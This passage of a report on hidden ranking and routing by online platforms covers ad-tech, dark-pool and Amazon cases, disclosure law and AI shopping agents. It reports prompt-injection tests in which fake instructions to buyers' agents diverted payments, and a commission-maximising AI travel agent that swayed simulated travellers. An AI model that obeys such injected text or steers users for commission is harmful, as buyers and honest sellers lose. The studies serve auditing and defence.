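When a web page loads, software auctions its advertising space in a fraction of a second. The publisher's ad server offers the space, an exchange runs the auction, and advertisers' buying tools send bids. Google ran a leading product at each of the three stages, so it acted for both the seller and the buyer and ran the auction between them.

Google's most secret adjustment was Project Bernanke, which began in 2013. Suppose two advertisers using Google's buying tool bid $10 and $6 for an ad space, and the best bid from anyone else is $3. The winner normally pays the runner-up's bid, so the publisher should get $6, before fees. In a lawsuit against Google, Texas and other states allege that it sometimes withheld the $6 bid, paid the publisher $3 and still charged the advertiser $6. They allege that Google pooled the other $3 to raise its advertisers' bids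 in auctions they would otherwise have lost to users of rival tools.

On this account, Google and some of its advertisers gained at the expense of publishers and competing tools. The project became public in 2021, when Google filed a court document without properly redacting it. Google acknowledged that Bernanke existed and that it hadn't told publishers how the project worked, but denied that the project was improper.

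The publishers had software that could log every auction, but they still didn't discover that bids were being withheld. To them, an auction with a withheld bid looks the same as one in which nobody else wanted the space.

In a separate case, a federal court has made findings. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, recounts that the Department of Justice and several states sued in 2023 and that Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google held an illegal monopoly. The ruling also covered policies that favoured Google in auctions, three of which Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, lists by name:

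- **First Look** gave Google's exchange a chance to buy the space before rival exchanges could compete for it.
- **Last Look** let Google's exchange see the best rival bid before making its own. If a rival offered $5.00, Google could win with $5.01.
- **Unified Pricing Rules** stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for others, which some had done to offset its advantages.

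Google announced the last of these in 2019. Publishers knew the rule and objected to it, but they depended too much on Google to leave. So publishing a rule doesn't stop a dominant platform from writing it for its own benefit, but here it let the people affected complain at once instead of eight years later.

The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange. On 2 September 2026 Judge Brinkema instead ordered Google to change its conduct, sparing it a breakup (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Google won't have to publish the code that decides its ad server's auctions, and a final judgment was due within 30 days, according to Rijo's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). Google has said it will appeal the finding of liability. Outsiders will therefore have to judge from auction results whether Google obeys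 the new restrictions, unless the court gives somebody access to the code.

### Share trading in the dark

A dark pool is a private share-trading venue that doesn't display pending orders. Pension funds use dark pools because a visible order for a million shares would move the price before they finished buying. The funds have to trust the operator because they can't see who else is trading or how the venue matches orders.

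The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in 2015 that the bank UBS had told only some users of its dark pool about an order type priced in fractions of a cent. UBS had offered the order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. If a pension fund was waiting to buy at $10.00, a trader who knew about the order type could bid $10.001 and go to the front of the queue for an extra tenth of a cent per share. Rules also banned trading venues from accepting such prices.

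UBS also had a hidden feature that looks more like the protective steering supporters of undisclosed control have in mind. It kept selected orders from trading with market makers and high-frequency firms, which can profit at slower investors' expense. But only orders sent through UBS's own trading algorithms, a separate product, could get this protection, which gave customers who bought that product an advantage. UBS took about 30 months to tell all its users about the feature. It paid $14.4 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

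Barclays sorted the traders in its dark pool by how aggressively they behaved and let investors block the most aggressive ones, a protection it advertised. It then moved some aggressive traders into safer categories by hand, so investors who had blocked them continued to trade with them. New York's attorney general sued in 2014, using information from former employees. In 2016 Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $70 million, half to the SEC and half to New York.

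Barclays had, in effect, a public rule with secret details. The rule was sensible, and Barclays could have defended keeping the exact method private as a way to stop fast traders from disguising themselves. But Barclays could also make unlimited exceptions in private, which made the rule worthless to some investors. A marketplace's uncapped "integrity adjustments" have the same weakness. An inspector who compared the computed categories with the ones in use would have found the exceptions quickly.

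### The Featured Offer and Project Nessie

Amazon's "Buy Now" button, the Featured Offer, matters more to sellers than almost any position in the search results. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia cite an industry estimate that 83% of Amazon's sales go through it.

Amazon sometimes gives no seller the buy button, even though products without it are about 26% less likely to sell on a given day. In a lawsuit filed in September 2023, the FTC alleges that Amazon withholds the button from sellers because they charge less on other sites. Sellers who depend on the button then have to raise their prices elsewhere, so rival shops can't attract customers by being cheaper. Amazon replies that it is right not to promote offers that are poor value. A missing button is consistent with both explanations, and only Amazon's internal records could show which is closer to the truth.

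Hunold and colleagues found that online travel agents gave worse positions to hotels that were cheaper on a competing site, according to Garcia Pires and colleagues.

Lee and Musolff also found evidence that the button favours Amazon's own offers, though this bias deterred few sellers from entering. In 2022 Amazon settled an EU case by promising to treat all sellers equally when it awards the button. The settlement included no finding that Amazon had broken the law. Britain's competition authority later restricted Amazon's discretion too. Afterwards, lower-ranked sellers left the markets for top-rated products and moved into less popular niches, so the restriction did not help every small seller.

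Project Nessie shows what a platform can do with private knowledge of a market, although it wasn't steering, because it concerned the prices of goods that Amazon sold itself. The FTC alleges that the program predicted which price increases other online shops would match, and that Amazon raised those prices and kept them high once the others followed. Because no shop had to agree to anything, this may be a real-world case of the tacit collusion that the pricing simulations produced.

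The FTC estimates that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. It alleges that Amazon switched the program off during big sales events, when more people were watching, and then on again. Amazon says the program was meant to stop price-matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, didn't work as intended, and was scrapped years ago. In 2024 a judge let most of the FTC's case go ahead, and the court set the trial for February 2027.

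### How long the secrets lasted

| Practice | Time before it became public | How it became public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Bernanke | About 8 years | A badly redacted court filing | Alleged to be unlawful; Google denies it |
| UBS's shield for some orders | About 2½ years | UBS told its other users | Settled without admission |
| Barclays' overrides | About 2½ years | A lawsuit that drew on former employees | Settled with an admission |
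| Amazon's Project Nessie | About 8 years | The FTC's lawsuit and press reports | Alleged to be unlawful; awaiting trial |

These secrets came out through insiders, investigators and, in Google's case, a clerical mistake. None came out because a trading partner's software detected a problem. The dark pools' secrets lasted a much shorter time, possibly because a regulator could demand their records.

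These four cases show that abuse of undisclosed control is a real danger and takes much the same form in different industries. In each, the operator also earned money from one side of the trade or was a trader itself. eBay and the labour market's operator, which behaved better, had no products of their own to promote. The cases can't show how often such abuse happens, because legitimate uses, such as quietly demoting fraudsters, don't lead to lawsuits, and abuses that never leak can't be counted.

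### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents are far more capable than the bidding software of 2013, but greater capability would not have given publishers the withheld bids. A seller's agent today can run thousands of test searches to find a fixed boost in a ranking, but it can't run a similar test on a private auction in which it sees only its own bid and the result. For the same reason, steering by undisclosed routing, where the platform sends each request to one agent without telling the others, should be harder to detect than steering by ranking.

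An AI shopping platform could also hold a position much like Google's at three stages of one market. If it supplied the shopper's assistant, ranked the offers and gave sellers a pricing tool, it would know what both sides were willing to accept. None of the AI shopping platforms described earlier is known to have misused such a position.

The Amazon results apply less well to AI agents. Shoppers lost almost nothing from self-preferencing partly because some like Amazon's brands and want to find them quickly. An agent that compares every product doesn't need that help. An agent that stops at the first page may lose more than a person would, because it has no taste of its own that would lead it to scroll past a poor result.

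The threat of losing customers could become stronger or weaker. A dissatisfied employer on the labour market might leave, but one employer is a small loss. A developer whose agent shops for a million people could compare platforms systematically and move all of its business at once. A platform doesn't face that threat if its customers use the agent it gave them.

AI sellers might also remove a limit on a marketplace's power to raise prices. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia suggest that marketplaces use broad fee categories partly because small retailers couldn't cope with a different fee for every customer. A seller's AI agent could handle such fees, so the marketplace could charge close to its most profitable fee on each request, promote the cheapest seller every time and still leave buyers paying monopoly prices. A public rule about ranking wouldn't prevent this unless it also covered fees.

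## Can undisclosed steering be detected and challenged?

Accountability requires a record of what happened, a benchmark for what should have happened, someone who can compare the two, and a remedy if they differ. Publishers in Google's advertising auctions had a record, but it lacked the withheld bids. Barclays had both a record and a benchmark, but investors couldn't see either.

The benchmark is often the hardest part to supply. Seller A can prove that it ranked below seller B, but if B was cheaper, the order alone doesn't prove wrongdoing. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority notes in its contribution to the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) that a platform's own product may rank first because it has the lowest price, so the authority looks for self-preferencing in how the product reached that position. No ranking is neutral, since someone has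 to decide how much price matters compared with quality. An auditor can use the platform's published rule or a legal standard as the benchmark, or remove the suspected motive and see how the ranking changes.

### The same trip with and without the sales pitch

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) takes the last approach. When an online travel agent replaces its list of hotels with a chat assistant, a page of options can shrink to one sentence of advice, with no obvious place for a "Sponsored" tag. Hotels and airlines also pay different commissions. Liu wanted to give a company's compliance officer a measure of how many more offers the same travellers accept for the same trips because of the sales pitch.

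The evidence comes from a simulated travel market. One AI model, instructed to maximise commission, plays the travel agent and recommends a hotel and flight bundle. A second model plays the traveller and reads the recommendation both as the travel agent's own message and as a plain template giving the price, commission rate and extras.

The traveller's model doesn't decide whether to book. It rates how well the bundle seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, and how risky and how urgent the booking feels. A fixed formula converts the ratings into money:

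adjustment = budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The traveller accepts the bundle if its value minus its price, plus this adjustment, reaches a set threshold. The adjustment can't exceed 5% of the budget in either direction.

Suppose a traveller with a $1,000 budget considers a bundle worth $20 more than its price, and accepts only if that $20 plus the amount added by the model's ratings reaches $40. After the plain template, the model rates trust at 0.9 and everything else at 0. That adds $13.50, for a total of $33.50, so the traveller declines. For the same trip, the sales message raises the rating for fit to 0.5. That adds another $15, bringing the total to $48.50, so the traveller accepts.

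Liu compared 143 such pairs for each of two traveller models:

| Traveller's model | Accepted after plain facts | Accepted after sales message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 48.95% | 56.64% | +7.69 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.84% | 64.34% | +3.50 points |

With Qwen, the sales message turned twelve refusals into acceptances and one acceptance into a refusal. If the message made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 0.3% of the time. With Llama, all five changes were from refusal to acceptance. Five changes would all go in the same direction by chance 6.25% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% standard. Liu later ran a larger test of 270 pairs with Llama. Acceptance was 2.96 percentage points higher with the message, and all eight changes were from refusal to acceptance. Eight changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 0.8% of the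 time.

### What the audit misses

Liu chose travellers who were close to undecided, so 7.69 points is not the effect on all customers. The travellers were small AI models, not real people, and their ratings passed through a formula that Liu wrote.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the commission, because an enthusiastic message from an honest travel agent might beat a bare list of facts too. Liu had a version of the travel agent instructed to serve the traveller's welfare, but left it out of the paired test. Including it would show how much of the difference comes from the commission and how much from ordinary salesmanship. The travel agent also hedged or declined to recommend anything in 55.9% of its messages, above the 20% limit in Liu's quality check, so one that recommended more readily might have steered more.

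The audit's largest gap is that it holds the bundle fixed, so it tests the message but not the choice of bundle. A platform would score zero if it always recommended the hotel paying the highest commission but described it in strictly factual terms. To catch this, an auditor could equalise the commission rates, rerun the travel agent and see whether it recommends a different hotel.

Plain facts were not neutral either. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama rated the template's fit at 0.60 on average, while Qwen rated it at 0.01. The same required disclosure could therefore help sell a trip to one buyer's agent and have little effect on another.

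### Outside tests, inspections and buyers' agents

An outsider could collect a travel agent's real messages and write plain versions of them, but only someone with access to the system could change the commission it responds to. Methods of audit differ mainly in this kind of access:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Whether the results change when one detail of a request changes | The reason for the change, and private routing or auctions |
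| Inspection of code and logs | The rule in use, manual exceptions and withheld offers | Anything absent from the logs, and why an AI model preferred one offer |
| Checks by a buyer's own agent | Real offers from several platforms at the moment of purchase | Offers that no platform returned, and effects too small to show in one buyer's purchases |

Outside testers can detect a large, fixed boost with a few dollars' worth of searches and without seeing the code. But a platform that recognises the tester can turn the boost off during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. An auditor's searches therefore need to look like ordinary shopping, and some may have to end in a purchase.

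An inspector needs to see the code that actually ran, and a sealed commitment can help prove that the code shown is the same. AI models make inspection harder. The Danish authority warns in its OECD note that a ranking may now depend on an underlying model, its training, the software that manages its outputs and the application built on top, and that even the platform may not fully understand all of these. By reading the code, an inspector could learn what instructions the model received, but not why it put one hotel first. To find that out, the inspector would have to rerun logged requests with one input changed, such as the commission. This combines inspection with the method behind TourMart and is probably the best test for AI-produced rankings.

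Shoppers are poor at detecting steering on their own. Liu describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". People chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time with an AI assistant and 22.4% of the time with traditional search, and most people didn't notice the steering.

### Agents that answer to the buyer

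*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes agents that users control and that act only in users' interests. Such an agent would still need a service to match buyers with sellers, but it could watch that service for predatory behaviour more closely than a person could, and switch to another. For example, it could send the same request to three shops before every purchase and keep the answers. If thousands of users pooled those records, they would have a continuous outside audit based on real shopping.

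This is an argument about how agents could develop, and Kapoor and colleagues take several objections to it seriously. People may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient. Researchers don't yet know how to make an agent reliably loyal. A company that builds a loyal agent has to make money, and may later turn it into the kind of agent it was meant to replace. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents lie on a spectrum between the two kinds, and that moving towards the user's end is worthwhile even if nobody reaches it. They also propose public access to open models, so that no company can withdraw the technology, and credentials certifying an agent's duty to its user.

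The objection about money is the most serious one for shopping. Shopify already offers developers a share of the sales from promoted products, and an agent whose developer takes that money is a poor source of evidence against the scheme. Weak judgement is less of a problem, because an agent that is misled by a steered ranking can still record what the platform showed it for someone else to analyse later.

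### When a platform shuts the agent out

Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict these agents in any way they can. They suggest that regulators stop platforms from blocking agents on the pages people use, and perhaps require platforms to give authorised agents a direct connection.

American law hasn't gone that far, as Amazon's case against Perplexity shows. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the trial judge found "strong evidence" in March 2026 that Perplexity had broken computer-access laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. Perplexity argued that Amazon was suppressing a product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

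The appeals court vacated that order on the grounds that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon. That reasoning depends on how the agent works, as Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Perplexity's browser runs on the shopper's own computer, sends screenshots to the company and receives instructions on where to click. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), and it left its ruling in place when Amazon tried again in September.

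The ruling weakens one legal claim against agents but doesn't give them a right of access. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, and the court didn't order it to make its site work for agents. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and visits Amazon directly might also fare worse.

When a platform blocks an agent, the market loses a possible sale and a source of evidence about steering. Outside auditors need much the same access as these agents, and a platform could hinder audits nearly as much by admitting agents only if they agree not to compare or record results. A platform may have good security reasons to stop an unknown agent at the checkout, but it has much weaker reasons to refuse searches from an accredited auditor.

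### What platforms have to disclose

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation has the most direct rule on ranking. Article 5 requires a platform to tell sellers the main factors in its ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. If sellers can pay for a better position, the platform must explain the effect of paying. Article 7 requires it to disclose any special treatment of its own products. The platform does not have to publish exact weights or anything that would help sellers manipulate the results at consumers' expense. It must normally give 15 days' notice before changing the listed factors, except to address unforeseen and imminent dangers such as fraud.

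The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal most of this regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that it overlaps with newer laws. A June note from the Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), reported that member states largely agreed on that part of the package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October that the Council was ready to negotiate with the European Parliament. The ranking duty still applies until the two agree.

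Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, one of the newer laws, requires online platforms to tell users the main factors in their recommendations and why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a recommendation option that isn't based on profiling. These platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit and explain their systems to regulators on request. Article 17 entitles a seller to a statement of reasons if a platform demotes its listing for breaking the platform's terms, but not if the seller simply loses to a competitor.

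The Digital Markets Act regulates the ranking itself. Article 6(5) forbids designated "gatekeepers" from favouring their own products and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the ranking harmed anyone.

These two laws would not completely replace the one the Commission wants to repeal. The Digital Services Act exempts small platforms from Article 27, and the ban on self-preferencing covers only gatekeepers. After repeal, a medium-sized marketplace that favoured its own products might no longer have to tell sellers that it did so.

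EU consumer law also requires platforms to tell shoppers the main ranking factors and whether a seller paid for its position. In November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would go further and ban any trader's interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The maximum fine would be 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal does not make clear whether deceiving a consumer's AI agent would count.

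Britain kept its own version of the Platform-to-Business Regulation when it left the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets Britain's competition authority impose rules on companies it designates, including rules against self-preferencing. The authority designated Google's search business in October 2025.

The United States has no general law requiring platforms to explain their rankings, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception. In 2020 it settled with LendEDU, a student-loan comparison site that called its rankings objective. The agency alleged that LendEDU sold positions to the highest bidder. An American platform that makes no claims about its ranking is therefore harder to challenge than one that makes false claims.

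China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their systems. China's E-Commerce Law requires marketplaces to let shoppers sort products by measures such as price and sales, and to label paid positions as advertisements.

| | Aims | Factors | Weights | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation, and Britain's version | No | Main ones | Relative importance | Usually 15 days' notice |
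| EU Digital Services Act | No | Main ones | Relative importance | Notice of significant changes |
| EU Digital Markets Act | No fixed list | Conditions must be transparent | No fixed list | No fixed list |
| United States | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| China's 2022 rules | Yes | Main mechanisms | No | No set notice period |

### Whether these rules reach AI agents

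The Platform-to-Business Regulation defines ranking regardless of the technology used to present it, so a list sent to an AI agent should count as a ranking. But the regulation covers only services that have contracts with businesses and connect them with consumers. It would not cover a marketplace where companies' agents hire one another, and it probably would not cover an independent assistant that recommends shops it has no contract with.

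The Danish authority worries that transparency rules may not fit chatbots that return one answer instead of a list. The Digital Markets Act addresses this, since its definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and applies even when the user sees a single result. However, the Act covers only gatekeepers' designated services. The Digital Services Act covers recommendations made through a platform's software, which could include results sent to an agent, but it is less clear whether a chat assistant counts as an online platform.

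China's rules cover algorithms that rank, dispatch or generate content, so they apply to some routing as well as ranking. American deception law applies regardless of the technology used, but it protects consumers, and a court would have to decide how it applies when only their software was misled.

All of these rules assume that a person reads the disclosure. An agent could use the disclosure much better if it came as data with each set of results, but neither of the main shopping protocols requires that.

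### When the published factors are too vague

Critics object that a platform can obey a disclosure rule and still explain almost nothing. Suppose seller A's platform states only that it ranks by quality and price. That statement is consistent with ranking either A or B first. Under the scoring formula used earlier, with the two weights adding up to 1, A comes first if quality's weight is above about 0.35, and B comes first if it is lower.

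Surveys by the Danish authority support the critics. In 2019, the year before the EU's ranking duty took effect, 19% of Danish firms selling through online marketplaces found the ordinary ranking criteria unclear, compared with 26% in 2024. The share who thought the platform ranked its own products higher rose from 9% to 18%. However, the two samples differed, and the surveys recorded sellers' impressions, not whether platforms complied. Only 16% of firms in the 2024 survey knew the rules well. A study for the Commission also found many of the regulation's provisions vague, and attributed the regulation's limited effect to weak enforcement and low awareness.

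Evidence on the other laws is less complete. In 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments to the Commission under the Digital Services Act, including more transparency about its recommendations. Amazon's own brands ranked lower in its search results soon after the EU designated it a gatekeeper, but an American lawsuit that began in the same month may also explain the drop. Comparable surveys of sellers under the British, American and Chinese rules are hard to find.

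One reply to the critics is that a slightly more precise rule can be binding. If the platform must also state that quality counts for more than price, quality's weight is above 0.5 and the platform has to rank A first. It could still attribute a different ranking to a minor factor it didn't list, because EU law requires only the main ones. It would therefore also need to publish a cap on the combined effect of all unlisted factors.

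A platform commits itself to more by denying that a factor affects its results than by listing the factors that do. OpenAI said that the merchant's fee did not affect ChatGPT's results. An inspector could test that claim by rerunning requests with a different fee, without knowing how much weight the platform gives each factor.

The Danish authority doubts that consumers can make much use of disclosures about paid boosts. A label shows that a seller paid but not how far the payment moved the product up the ranking, and a shopper who ignores every boosted product may miss a good one. In the authority's research on hotel bookings, a boost raised demand four times as much as a price discount. An AI agent could do more with the information. If the platform disclosed its scores and the 15% boost, a buyer's agent could divide B's score of 1.07 by 1.15 to get 0.93, then put A back in first place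 with its score of 1.03.

### Getting a remedy in time

The Commission began investigating Google's favouring of its own shopping service in 2010, and the final judgment came in 2024. The Digital Markets Act was supposed to make enforcement faster, but an investigation of Google Search that began in March 2024 was still open in June 2026. The travel company eDreams went to a French court that year instead of waiting. A seller that depends on one marketplace could go out of business long before such a case ends.

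The kind of evidence also limits the remedy. An audit like TourMart provides better support for a fine or an order to change the system than for compensating buyers. It might show that eight more travellers in every hundred accepted a trip, but on a live platform each traveller sees only one message, so nobody can tell which eight would otherwise have refused. Sellers are easier to compensate if the platform has kept its logs, because an inspector can remove the secret boost, rerun the old requests and count how often seller A should have come first.

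## Which approach risks wider market failure?

Systemic risk is the danger that a failure will spread because many agents react alike or react to one another. An inspector can compensate seller A by replaying old requests, but nobody can rerun a whole market that has stopped working.

Both approaches can cause wider market failure. A published rule gives every seller's agent the same target. If a platform announces that delivery speed will count double from 1 March, thousands of agents may switch to the same fast courier that morning and overwhelm it. An undisclosed change catches sellers' agents unprepared. They see their orders vanish and can't tell a new ranking from a software fault or an attack, just as the French merchant missing from Shopify's search couldn't. Some may cut prices, while others may stop selling or flood the platform with test searches, and each reaction changes what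 the remaining agents see.

### One model behind most of the buyers

Suppose 60% of buyers' agents run on the same AI model, and every agent picks seller X 30% of the time. The platform then changes its ranking, and that model starts picking X 50% of the time. If the other agents don't react, X's market share rises by 0.6 × 20 = 12 percentage points at once.

On a platform with 10,000 orders a day, seller X goes from 3,000 orders to 4,200. If it can pack only 3,500, it ships 700 late on the first day. X then falls in a ranking that counts late deliveries, and the same 60% of agents move together to another seller, which may be no better prepared. Meanwhile, X's rivals have lost 1,200 orders a day between them, and their agents may all cut prices in response.

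| Share of agents on the affected model | Searches to which the change applies | Market share that moves | Orders that move each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 12 points | 1,200 |
| 20% | All | 4 points | 400 |
| 60% | One in ten | 1.2 points | 120 |

Publishing the change a week early wouldn't reduce the 12 points, but it would give X time to hire more packers. Introducing the change gradually would help under either approach. The model's developer can also cause this kind of shock with an update, even if the platform doesn't change its ranking, like the update that switched Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference from the bottom row of a page to the top.

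### When the fastest seller wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with AI agents on both sides. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which sell either Mexican food or contractors' services. Customers' agents search, ask questions and pay, while businesses' agents answer and make offers. A purchase counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer asked for. For example, a customer who values a meal with parking at $20 and pays $9 gains $11 if parking is included and loses the $9 if it isn't.

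The agents strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and the third offer almost never. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although GPT-4.1 was less biased in one test, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. They conclude that even a better offer will usually lose if it arrives late, but they don't measure how much better a late offer would have to be to win.

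If most buyers' agents favour the first offer they receive, sellers gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell, and the market can drift towards fast, mediocre offers. A platform with undisclosed routing could also pick the winner by sending a request to one seller a second before the others.

Agents can share other weaknesses. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. A platform that changed how many results it shows by default could therefore hurt every buyer using a particular model at once, without intending to steer anyone.

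The manipulation tests gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or fake instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though Gemini sometimes followed the most forceful fake instructions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often sent every payment to the manipulator. If all the buyers' agents in a market used one of those models, a single paragraph of fake instructions could divert every payment from honest sellers, whereas in a market with several models, the resistant agents would keep buying from them.

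These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The market was also static, so agents didn't learn from earlier rounds and sellers never reacted to a sudden loss of orders. Bansal and colleagues suggest using their market to test unexpected shocks and coordinated attacks. Those tests would provide the evidence most needed to answer this question.

### Disclosing rules and disclosing identities

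Openness can weaken a market if it reveals the wrong thing. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulated a labour market of 25 AI agents, five from each of five model families. Each agent outsourced its own user's tasks, such as data analysis or document editing, and bid for other agents' tasks. Buyers had to pay at least half the agreed price and decided on the rest after seeing the work. The simulation ran ten times under each version of the rules, with 24 rounds per run.

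In one version of the experiment, agents also learned which model family they were dealing with. Trade between families fell sharply, the largest effect of any change that Liu and colleagues tested, but neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. A buyer that deals only with its own family may miss a better-qualified seller from another.

Such a split could make some failures worse and contain others. If a faulty update disabled one family, its agents would lose their usual buyers and sellers at once, but agents in the other families might barely be affected.

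The experiment disclosed who the agents were, not how the platform chose between them, so its result isn't evidence against publishing ranking rules. In every version, agents could see how much of the agreed price their trading partners had paid in the past. Agents with better payment records tended to finish wealthier, although the correlation (0.44) doesn't prove that the records caused it. A platform can therefore publish its ranking rule and each agent's record of conduct without revealing the model behind each agent. It could also publish market-wide figures, such as the 60% in the example above, to warn everyone that the market depends heavily on one model.

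Liu and colleagues also tried removing three failing agents every three rounds instead of replacing the poorest one every six. Both the quality of work and agents' wealth fell. A ranking change that quickly bankrupts many sellers might do similar damage, whether or not the platform announced it.

### The flash crash

The closest precedent is share trading by much simpler software. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted on LSE's blog site, the company set its software to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute.

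High-speed traders bought many of the contracts at first. About ten minutes later they began selling, and they also traded contracts rapidly among themselves, as The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) explains. This raised the trading volume, so the company's software sold faster. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the software would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If the fast traders doubled the volume by trading with each other, it would try to sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers.

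The futures exchange's software paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, just as they reached their lowest price of the day. Individual shares had no such pause, and some sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell 9.2%, just short of the 10% that would have halted the whole American stock market, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020).

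After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below pre-crash levels. They let many other badly priced trades stand, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts. An investor who sold at 59% below the earlier price therefore got nothing back. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that the process "left few satisfied".

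The authorities responded with more precise public rules. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% or more in five minutes. FINRA asked to set clearer standards for cancelling trades and to "curtail its discretion", according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010).

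The crash shows that programs following simple rules can wreck a market together, and that people dislike learning only afterwards which losses the authorities will reverse. It isn't evidence that secrecy is more dangerous, because the exchanges' matching rules were already largely public.

### Whether published halts calm a market

A published limit may cause the panic it is meant to prevent. Traders who fear being locked in may rush to sell before a halt, pushing the price towards the limit, which is known as the magnet effect. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes a study whose mathematical model predicts this effect and a sharp rise in volatility as the price nears the limit. In an agent marketplace, buyers' agents might rush to order a product if the platform had announced that it would suspend sales when stock fell to a certain level.

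Evidence from real markets is mixed. China scrapped a market-wide halt in January 2016 after traders set it off twice in its first four days. In March 2020, falls in American shares triggered a 7% limit four times. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the limit, but quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market then stabilised near it. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' own trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts supported buying of the shares that had fallen most.

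*Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, compares hidden price limits with published ones, using 3,271 trading interruptions between 2011 and 2015 on Xetra, the German exchange's trading system, and on the Madrid exchange. Both exchanges replace continuous trading with a short auction when a share's price moves beyond set limits, which only Madrid publishes. The table compares the 15 minutes after an interruption with the 15 minutes before it.

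| | Xetra, hidden limits | Madrid, published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions studied | 2,337 | 934 |
| Minimum length | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Change in volatility | −23% | −20% |
| Change in orders available near the current price | −10% | −19% |

Clapham and colleagues found no significant difference between hiding the limits and publishing them, after adjusting for the length of the interruption, the width of the limits and market conditions. But the study compared only two exchanges, so any other difference between them could mask an effect. Some of the fall in volatility might also have happened without an interruption, since sudden price swings often die down by themselves. The study measures what happened around each interruption, so it can't show whether publishing the limits caused more of them.

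The hidden limits were probably not very secret. Clapham and colleagues estimated them from trading data, and the same method, tested on Madrid's published limits, came within a quarter of a percentage point more than 81% of the time. Professional traders could make these estimates, but most small investors couldn't. A secret ranking boost puts sellers' agents in a similar position, because large sellers can afford to find it.

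Most exchanges publish the limits that trigger a trading halt. *Circuit Breakers*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, surveyed 44 trading venues in 2016 and found that 92% of those with halts disclosed both the limits and how they set them. Three withheld some details, mainly because they feared that traders would trigger a halt on purpose.

Interruptions also reduced volatility less when many shares were in trouble on the same day, so pausing one product at a time may work worst in a market-wide failure.

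### Analysing a market before agents enter it

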